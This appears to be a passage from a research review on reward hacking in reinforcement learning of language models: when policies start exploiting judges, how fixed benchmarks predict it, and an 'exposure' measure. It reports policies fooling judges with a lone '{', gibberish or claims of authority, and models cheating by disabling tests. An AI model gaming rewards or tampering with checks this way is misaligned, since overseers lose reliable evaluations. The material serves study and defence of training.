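A run of 100 steps would have found two of the eight biases, a run of 400 steps four, and a run of 500 steps six. Every bias earned the same bonus, so the size of the bonus doesn't explain why the policy found some biases sooner than others.

Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the timing by how strongly the feature is associated with good answers. Their odds ratio compares the odds of the feature in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means training for quality makes the feature more common even without the bonus, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. The table fits this explanation fairly well, but it has only six data points. They also say the pattern holds for other bonus sizes, but their own figures don't support that. With a bonus of 0.3, the policy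 found the word bias on HealthBench at step 133 and the layout bias on VerInstruct at step 316, although the word bias had the lower odds ratio (0.79 against 0.88).

A trial run also shows how fast an exploit spreads after the policy discovers it. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, which could easily happen between two checkpoints. The three-part layout took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Changing the bonus barely affected that speed, probably because the policy had difficulty producing the layout. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked it to produce each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the layout and at least 95% with the others.

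The damage is easy to underestimate. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. With the word bias it reached 44.4 and with the friendly-closing bias 43.2, so both policies still improved, but they lost most of the improvement they could have had. A tester who only compares the end of a run with its beginning would call both runs a success. (With self-praise the score fell to 36.1, which nobody would miss.)

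An agent based on a language model looks for exploits in the saved answers by reading the training log, without access to the gold reward. It compares early and late answers, picks out a suspicious feature, and counts it at several checkpoints to narrow down the step where it began to increase sharply. The agent detected the exploit in all six runs, at about five cents per run. Its estimate of that step was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each checkpoint separately missed three of the six exploits. The published comparison leaves out the two runs without an exploit, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

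### Which settings change the result

Chance alone makes a large difference to when a model starts exploiting a loophole, so a single run gives only a rough idea of the onset. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 runs on programming problems with a known loophole. Their reward came from running code, not from a learned model, but the training algorithm was GRPO, as in the experiments above. They defined the onset as the first step at which half of the answers exploit the loophole. For each of eight training set-ups, they made ten runs and used the median onset of five to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 24% on average and by 45% in the worst set-up.

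Sampling more answers per prompt made the onset earlier. If one answer in a thousand contains an exploit, a training step with 256 answers has a 23% chance of including it, and one with 1,024 answers has a 64% chance. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, also led to an earlier onset than many other prompt orders. Four orders that Deng and colleagues chose using a simulator delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard ones. A developer who tests with one order and trains with another could badly misjudge when the onset will come.

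Whether an exploit appears can depend on the prompts. In CHERRL, the policy found the bonus for friendly closings within 68 steps on medical questions but never found it on instruction-following tasks, where such closings are rare. A solo run should therefore use the same mixture of prompts as the planned training.

Policy size seems to matter less. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o mini as a rubric judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges checked the criteria that GPT-4o mini had newly marked as satisfied. For each policy, they unanimously rejected about 39% of these new credits at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points. Yang and colleagues likewise saw gold reward fall after its peak at every size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

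The type of policy may matter more than its size. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares three Qwen policies and reports that, after identical training, they cheated on programming problems at widely different rates. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% after it.

Small runs can sometimes stand in for large ones. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter policy, after measuring how often the larger policy cheated before training. The predicted medians were off by 11% on average, a smaller error than five real runs of the larger policy gave. But both policies faced the same loophole on the same problems, and the simulator can't predict an exploit that never occurred in the small runs.

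### What a clean run is worth

One of Deng and colleagues' runs with the larger policy took about 49 GPU-hours (four A100 chips for about 12 hours), so five seeds took about 245. The CHERRL experiments took about 2,000 GPU-hours on newer H100 chips, or roughly 140 per reported run. Deng and colleagues' runs generated about 59,000 answers each, while the best-of-1,024 test described earlier needed over 500,000. But a best-of-n pool can be reused, while each new reward model needs its own solo runs. With twenty candidates, it makes sense to screen them all with best-of-n and run training only against the few that pass.

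A failed run proves that ordinary training can find an exploit, but a clean run shows only that one policy, with one set of prompts and settings, didn't find an exploit that the gold measure could detect in the time allowed. Repeating the run with different seeds reduces the uncertainty slowly. After three clean runs, the chance that the next one fails could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and after five it could be as high as 45%. Even a hundred clean runs of 300 steps would not reveal a collapse that always comes after step 400.

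The gold measure is the other weak point. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on learned judges, describes policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. The policies' answers also fooled the gold judge, so the training and gold scores would have risen together and the run would have shown no sign of a problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a subtler case. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with a much more accurate judge, its scores rose together with those of the three stronger judges, and the share of rejected credits showed no upward trend, so the run was clean by the protocol above. But all of these judges used the same rubrics. Judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers*. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded,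 but also less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. A gold measure that shares the proxy's rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out, so at least some of the gold ratings should come from people or judges who haven't seen it.

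## Can tests on fixed answers replace optimization?

Optimizing against a reward model takes hundreds of thousands of generated answers or hundreds of GPU-hours. A *fixed test* needs much less compute because the reward model only scores existing, labelled answers. Each item usually pairs a good answer with a bad one, and the model's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. A typical reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes to score the answers to the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

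Accuracy weights every pair equally, while optimization selects the highest-scoring answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains an exploit that outscores everything else. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the exploit lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On a test of 1,865 items, chance alone shifts accuracy by about one point. Yet best-of-1,000 would select the exploit for 63% of prompts. The stored answers may also contain no exploits, because a policy in training produces answers that didn't exist when the test was built.

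### When accuracy would be enough

If random noise were a reward model's only fault, accuracy would be all a tester needed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* works this out for gold rewards and errors that are independent and normally distributed, as in the toy case above. Let $s$ be the share of a gain in proxy reward that gold reward matches. The paper links $s$ to accuracy $a$ numerically, but the relationship also has an exact form:

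$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

About a tenth of the gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%.

To test whether real reward models follow this curve, the researchers trained ten of them on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. For every pairing, they compared the gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

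Some pairings of proxy and gold model were far from the pure-noise curve. With one gold model, gold reward hardly declined as best-of-n moved further from the starting policy. With another, gold reward declined for nearly every proxy, although the proxies' accuracies were similar. A tester therefore couldn't predict from accuracy whether there would be a turning point.

The test's usefulness also depends on which pairs it contains. The most informative pairs compare a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and an excellent answer with a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further up the gold model's ranking. A test made of easy pairs gives little information about the reward model's accuracy in that higher part of the ranking.

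### Which answers to store

Kim and colleagues looked for a fixed test that would predict the results of optimization. They summarized those results in one number, the *degree of overoptimization* γ. To calculate it, they fitted the best-of-n formula from earlier to two curves of real quality:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL distance and $k$ is its largest value in the test, about 2.4. The curve $f$ shows the gain in quality when the gold measure picks the answers, and $g$ shows the gain when the reward model picks them. A γ of 0 means the reward model picks as well as the gold measure, and a γ of 1 typically means it does no better than chance.

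Despite its name, γ can be the same for a reward model that improves answers slowly and one that eventually makes them worse. Suppose $f(x) = x$. Reward models with $g(x) = 0.5x$ and $g(x) = x(1 - 0.3125x)$ both have a γ of 0.5. The first improves the answers throughout. The second improves them faster at first, but quality peaks at about best-of-34 and has lost a quarter of its gain by best-of-860.

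Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 openly available reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with two policies. For the first, a Mistral model specialized in mathematics, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 when the gold measure was a correct final answer. In their published results, a linear fit on γ explains 99% of the variation in best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems, but this was almost certain because best-of-64 accuracy is a point on the curve that γ summarizes. The figure is 89% for best-of-64 on 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam and 75% for PPO runs against ten of the reward models, which is better evidence that γ measures something useful.

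They then built 16 fixed tests from the same 500 problems and checked how well each predicted γ. The table shows eight of them. The last column gives r², the share of the variation in γ that a linear fit to the test score explains, for the first policy and checkable answers.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | How an item counts | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human solution | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | One pair | 0.03 |
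| The human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | One pair | 0.18 |
| The human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | One pair | 0.82 |
| The human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Right answer must beat all three | 0.21 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 |
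| The human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | Right answer must beat all three | 0.92 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Every right answer must beat every wrong one | 0.94 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average of nine pairs | 0.89 |

The first row copies the mathematics part of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and it predicts almost nothing. The correct answers are human solutions that skip steps and average 219 tokens, while the wrong answers are long-winded ones from GPT-4, so a reward model can pass by favouring short answers. One small reward model got 95.1% on this test, but its accuracy fell to 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions at greater length. This model's γ was 0.99, the worst of all 14 reward models. A Qwen model that was second-best under best-of-64 got only 66.4% on the RewardBench-style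 test.

Wrong answers from several models worked much better than one wrong answer rewritten in several styles, because different models make different mistakes.

The last two rows of the table use identical answers and differ only in the scoring. The strict version predicts γ better (0.94 against 0.89), but the average of nine pairs predicts the PPO results better (0.83 against 0.74). Kim and colleagues take this as a case of Goodhart's law and advise using γ to check a test, not as the target when designing one. Their explanation is plausible, since PPO learns from score differences among all the answers it samples, not just from which one scores highest. But the ten trained policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 problems, each with a standard error of about two points, so luck could easily account for the difference between 0.83 and 0.74.

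The advice about variety seems to hold outside mathematics too. On programming problems, a test with three right and three wrong answers from different models predicted best-of-16 results better than existing benchmarks did. On safety prompts, its rank correlation with best-of-16 results was above 0.6, while that of RM-Bench, an existing benchmark, was strongly negative.

### Ranking answers to the same prompt

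A judge can agree with human ratings overall and still be poor at choosing between answers. Some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge whose scores reflect this will agree with the ratings across a whole dataset. That agreement doesn't help best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt. It doesn't help GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes any part of the score that all answers to a prompt share.

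In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but this fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

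Ties caused a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 scores, and 67% of pairs tied. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge ties them all, the selected answer is worth 0.74 on average. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. But with four answers and a fixed token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

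Easy test items hide these problems. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at telling the other four answers apart. A tester should therefore use answers about as similar as those the optimizer will choose between, and report the correlation within prompts. Landesberg estimates that best-of-4 needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4 to achieve half the possible improvement. Among five other judges, GPT-5.2 reached 0.70 and Llama 3.3 only 0.23.

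Most of these answers came from different models or system prompts, whereas best-of-n usually draws all its answers from one policy. In a pilot that drew them from one policy, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot used just 24 prompts, so the 2.2% figure is very uncertain.

### From test scores to trained policies

A fixed test should be judged by whether reward models that score higher on it produce better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a test built with this in mind. One part has 16,038 pairs of answers voted on by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 stored responses to each, all from the same model.

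The second part is between a fixed test and optimization. It requires no new responses, but the 32 responses are enough to plot a best-of-n curve up to 2.5 nats. On programming problems, many reward models selected worse answers as the number of responses grew, even over this short distance. A test with one pair per prompt would have missed this decline.

Frick and colleagues then trained a language model with several different reward models and let Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. Among the leading reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. A benchmark can become less useful once developers build reward models to do well on it, though the length bias that Kim and colleagues found may also have contributed.

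RewardBench 2 uses mostly new prompts, and for each one the reward model must pick the one good answer among four, so random guessing scores 25%. A separate part, on questions with several correct answers, is scored differently. Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with best-of-16 results for 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87.

The results for training were quite different. They ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu policy, which averaged 54.1 before training. Tulu is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below average different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

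| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with Tulu comparisons in their training data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on other comparisons | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu and made deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

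The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking among 16 answers, but training a policy with it raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Another reward model, which scored 49.8 on the benchmark, raised the average to 60.2. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same family as the policy, and that its training prompts should resemble those used in PPO. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

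The reason the mismatch matters is less clear. Reward models slightly favour text from their own family, which may contribute. Trouble ranking the Tulu policy's answers can't fully explain it, because the Llama-based reward models ranked them very well in the best-of-16 test. These models are probably weak at scoring answers that the policy starts to write only during training, which neither RewardBench 2 nor a small best-of-n test contains.

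These runs give little information about the turning point. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen from several settings, so two reward models could get the same figure even if one policy stayed at its peak and the other collapsed soon afterwards. The runs also used a KL penalty. A developer who trains longer or with a weaker penalty may find larger differences among the nine reward models that look equivalent here.

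### Disturbing the stored answers

A tester can get more out of stored answers by changing them in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, measure whether such changes make a reward model less confident in the better answer. For each pair $i$, they use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the score difference into a probability $M_i$ that the good answer wins. They calculate it again after the change, as $M_i'$, and take the drop $\Delta_i = M_i - M_i'$. The size of the effect is

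$$\hat{e} = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_i}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta_i}$$

A sign-flip test checks whether chance could explain the drop. It flips the sign of each $\Delta_i$ at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. If the change has no systematic effect, a drop is as likely as a rise, so the real result should look like a typical flipped one. A reward model fails only if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a margin set in advance. The margin is needed because even a trivial drop is significant in a large enough test.

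Zang and colleagues apply ten kinds of change, such as odd spacing around punctuation, and correct for the extra false alarms that come from running ten tests. Their method detects weaknesses that accuracy doesn't show. If the reward model's probability that the good answer is better falls from 0.95 to 0.60 on a typical pair, the good answer still scores higher and accuracy stays the same, but most of the margin between the two answers is gone.

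The method only finds sensitivity to changes that someone thought of, and the result depends on which model wrote the answers being changed. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording lowered scores far more when the solutions came from a policy trained against a reward model, so such tests probably reveal more when run on answers from an optimized policy.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) uses changes of this kind to detect exploitation by policies. Its Evaluator Stress Test changes features such as format, checks that the meaning has stayed the same, and uses the effect on the score to separate exploitation from real improvement. On 1,200 human-labelled language-model examples, 74.2% of its alarms were correct and it caught 78.6% of the exploitation. It also gave warnings before quality declined.

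Those figures would make it a useful alarm during a solo run, but about a quarter of its alarms are false and it misses a fifth of the cases. For games and simulated robots, the paper reports 78.4% correct alarms and 81.7% of cases caught, on 2,156 labelled episodes. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported exactly the same figures, on the same number of episodes, for six detectors that don't rely on such changes. It is therefore unclear what the stress test adds in that setting.

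### Rejecting is easier than approving

Fixed tests are good at rejecting bad reward models. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the three reward models that scored below 45 all led to worse policies than any of the nine Tulu-based models that scored about 50 or more. Among those nine, a higher score did not mean a better policy. But a badly designed test can reject the wrong models. A developer using the RewardBench-style mathematics test would have kept the worst of Kim and colleagues' 14 reward models and dropped one of the best.

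A high benchmark score doesn't show that a reward model is safe to optimize against. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked twelfth of more than a hundred models on RewardBench 2, yet human judges confirmed all of Adv-RM's attacks on it. The top-ranked reward model on the same benchmark scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. The benchmark scores gave no indication of these failures, though ordinary training may never reach them.

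A developer with many candidates could therefore run a fixed test before the best-of-n screening described earlier. It should have several right and several wrong answers per prompt, similar in length and style, and some of them should come from the policy that will be trained. (How often a judge accepts a particular kind of wrong answer also comes from stored answers, and may help predict which flaw a policy will find.)

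The developer can then add exploits found by later best-of-n tests and solo runs to the stored set. When the developer retrains the reward model, the test shows within minutes whether a known exploit still works. Retraining may also create new exploits that the test can't detect, so the new version needs its own round of optimization.

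## Can one predict which flaw a policy will find?

A fixed test can measure how often a judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, but not whether a policy will learn to give that answer, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). They compared two judges for mathematics, each with 1.5 billion parameters. One was a general reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the other was the same model after they had fine-tuned it to check answers. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62%. During policy training, each judge gave a second opinion on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

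The policy's average on six benchmarks peaked at 57.3% with the less accurate judge, which caused no trouble, and at 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the reward assigned by GPT-4o later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

They then gave both judges worthless answers to 471 problems and counted how often each judge accepted them.

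| Worthless answer | Original judge accepts | Fine-tuned judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Empty symbols, such as "{" | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| A claim of authority that the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The original judge also failed often, and it accepted gibberish about twice as often as the judge that the policy fooled with gibberish. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the original judge, but even a weak policy can write "{".

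### How often the policy writes it, and how often the judge accepts it

Lyu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Training can reinforce an exploit only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs) and $\hat{p}$ is the *propensity*, the rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern. FPR is the judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. They predict that the policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

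They studied 14 families of patterns, mostly taken from Huang, Zeng and colleagues, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of these families, so they raised its propensity to produce them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They split the families into three groups and rotated these percentages in a Latin square, so that each group received each percentage once across three starting policies. This kept propensity independent of which patterns the judges accepted.

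The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 steps. In 24 of them, each of four judges was paired with all three starting policies on both hard and easy problems. Another nine runs used three other judges, held back to test whether the results carried over, on hard problems only. The last three were control runs with no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of accepted wrong answers on test problems rose by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

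The policy exploited the reward model in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither.

Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates exploited patterns from the rest, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, it was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for propensity. Exposure's lead over the false-positive rate looks small because a judge rejects many of the patterns nearly every time, and either measure rules those out. Exposure is more useful for choosing among the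 patterns that a judge does accept. The AUROC for the judge's overall accuracy was 0.379, which is below chance.

This largely solves the puzzle of the two judges. Lyu and colleagues measured the exact strings they planted, because a single string's rate can be far from its family's average. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%, a difference not visible in the family averages in the table above. When the same starting policies were trained with each judge on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the original judge in one of three, which was also the only one of those three where any pattern's exposure reached 1.92. In the main runs, no pattern below that level rose sharply in use.

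### An example in which the safer-looking flaw wins

The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is artificial. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure disagreed with one of the two rates, and recorded their predictions before training. One of these runs used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge.

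| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 2.58% | 69% | 4.55 | 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.56% | 86% | 1.24 | 170 |

The policy wrote "{" almost five times as often as "Thought process:", so "{" earned nearly four times as many rewards at the start, and the policy exploited it first. Someone who had tested only the judge would have expected the policy to exploit "Thought process:" instead.

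Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would find first in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in four runs, and propensity alone would have done so in the other two. In those two, the policy first found the less common pattern, which the judge accepted three times as often.

Exploitation began at a step roughly inversely proportional to exposure. For the run in the table, the formula fitted to the main runs predicted step 59, with a 90% range of 32 to 111. In all six runs, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central prediction.

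A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) suggests why. Under GRPO, a behavior that appears in a fraction $\pi$ of answers, with average advantage $\bar{A}$, gains log-weight in proportion to $\pi\bar{A}$ at each step. A behavior twice as common therefore also grows at twice the relative rate. While it is rare, and if $\bar{A}$ stays constant,

$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} \approx c\,\bar{A}\,\pi^2, \qquad t_{\text{takeoff}} \approx \frac{1}{c\,\bar{A}\,\pi_0}$$

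where $c$ is a constant of the training set-up and $\pi_0$ is the starting rate. Halving the starting rate doubles the wait. Under ordinary exponential growth, it would only add a fixed number of steps.

The timing rule is less dependable than the ranking. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy earned a hidden bonus for using a certain word in a story about an ancient forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and reached half of them in 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31%, 25 times rarer, but took only four times as long to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was in 48% of stories by step 100. A rare exploit may therefore only take a longer run to find, and the 1.92 threshold shouldn't be applied to runs of a different length or batch size.

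### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took off. The reason lies in how GRPO turns rewards into updates. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers. An accepted answer has a reward of 1, which is $1-q$ above the group's average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives its advantage:

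$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts seven, each of those seven gets 0.35. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

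The sign of the average effect probably matters even more. A judge sometimes rejects an exploit, and rejected answers lose probability. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time beats the average answer to a hard problem but does worse than the average answer to an easy one. Lyu and colleagues build this into a second score,

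$$\hat{p}\;\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. Its AUROC is 0.993, and it also ranks the first exploited pattern highest in all 18 exploited runs described so far. The score needs only one extra measurement, so a tester might as well use it instead of plain exposure.

Other work from 2026 also links the onset of exploitation to difficulty. Lyu and colleagues report that, in a coding environment called CATCH, onset depends on the policy's initial propensity to exploit and on how hard it is to earn reward. Deng and colleagues saw early onset when training began with easy problems. They suggest that this ordering groups the hard problems at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with an exploit.

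Policies can also find exploits on easy problems. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the policy had to follow formatting rules and earned a hidden bonus for the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the task was nearly impossible, after 47 when the policy already had full marks at the start, and after 77 when the task was moderately difficult. The exploits of Lyu and colleagues replace a solution, so they compete with correct answers, whereas "silver" can be added to a correct answer. Once every answer gets full marks for the task, the bonus is the only remaining difference in reward between them, and GRPO amplifies it. A tester should therefore use hard prompts to look for exploits that replace a solution, and both hard and very easy prompts to look for exploits that can be added to one.

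### Patches and takeovers

If a developer repairs the flaw a policy would have found, the policy may find another. Lyu and colleagues simulated such repairs by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This did not change which pattern the policy exploited first, so repairing the judge's most obvious flaw would not have helped. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different one instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

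Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would find first in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems and ordinary answers on 26%, so sampling the pattern barely reinforced it. The policy instead found the pattern with the third-highest exposure first.

These runs probably exaggerate how easily exploitation moves from one flaw to another, because planting 14 patterns ensured that there was another to exploit. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports reinforcement learning experiments in which an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and made it pass wrong answers. Adding one general check on style prevented further exploitation.

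The patch also has to address the cause. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes policies that exploit loopholes in simulated rules while the researchers keep adding patches. In environments about drug patents and credit cards, the policies adapted to the wording of the patches and kept the underlying exploit. Before training on a repaired judge, a developer can use it to regrade the remaining patterns and check whether any still has high exposure.

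One pattern can also replace another without any patch. In the example above, the judge accepted about a fifth of the policy's answers at the start, so both patterns beat the average. As "{" spread, the average acceptance rate in a group rose toward 69%, the rate for "{" itself. By then "{" had little advantage left, but "Thought process:", at 86%, still beat the average, and it had replaced "{" by step 300.

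In the six of Lyu and colleagues' runs that had a later exploit, the judge accepted the later exploit more often than the first. So the false-positive rate matters in a long run, but only among patterns that the policy still produces. In another of the two-pattern runs, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate disappeared from the policy's answers before it could take over, and the first exploit persisted.

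### A test result belongs to one policy and one judge

Exploitability depends on both the judge's false-positive rate and the policy's propensity. Three of Lyu and colleagues' runs used the same judge with different starting policies. The first pattern exploited was the one with the highest false-positive rate in only one of these runs.

*Countdown-Code* gives a more natural example, although its reward comes from a program, not a learned judge. The task is to combine given numbers into a target number, and a policy can cheat by changing either the problem or the test. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The others were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. By the end of the reinforcement learning that followed, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not cheated before did so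 in 96% of its answers, while Llama-3.1-8B still did not cheat.

The fine-tuning also affected which flaw the policy exploited. The 7-billion-parameter model nearly always cheated by disabling the test, while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat without fine-tuning changed the target number. A tester who had studied only the smaller model would have fixed the wrong flaw for the larger one.

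Which good answers a policy learns, like which exploits it finds, depends on the starting policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the best reward model can differ from one starting policy to another. Their proof uses two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a single excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never writes that answer gets the same low reward almost every time, so it learns very slowly. When they trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, the reward model that led to the highest gold reward varied between policies.

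So a test result applies only to the policy that was tested. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that policy size barely affected the turning point, but a small change to the fine-tuning data can matter a great deal. As long as the judge stays frozen, its false-positive rates remain valid, and the tester only has to measure the new policy's propensities. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for each set of problems, about 5% of the answers generated in one training run.

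### Where exposure may mislead

The evidence for exposure comes from a single small policy and 14 patterns known in advance. Twelve of the exploited runs share three starting policies, so they are less independent than they look. Planting the patterns also made their propensities far higher than they were naturally. Without planting, even a judge that accepted every pattern would have given a total exposure below 0.03, and none of the three control runs led to exploitation. Such small propensities are difficult to measure, because a policy may still produce a pattern up to seven or eight times in 10,000 answers when the pattern is missing from 4,000 samples.

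*Beam Model Technical Report* offers some support from a more realistic setting, without planted strings. It reports that how common a behavior was before reinforcement learning helped predict how common it would be afterwards, although training could change the rate dramatically. Combining that starting rate with the behavior's advantage under the reward, much the same two factors as in the planted-string work, gave more accurate predictions of how the behavior changed during training.

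A tester can look for exploits not known in advance by having the judge grade the policy's own samples and reading the wrong answers the judge accepts. Grouping these answers by type gives a rough exposure for each type. This method finds only exploits that are already common enough to appear in the samples, and someone still has to recognize which accepted answers belong together.

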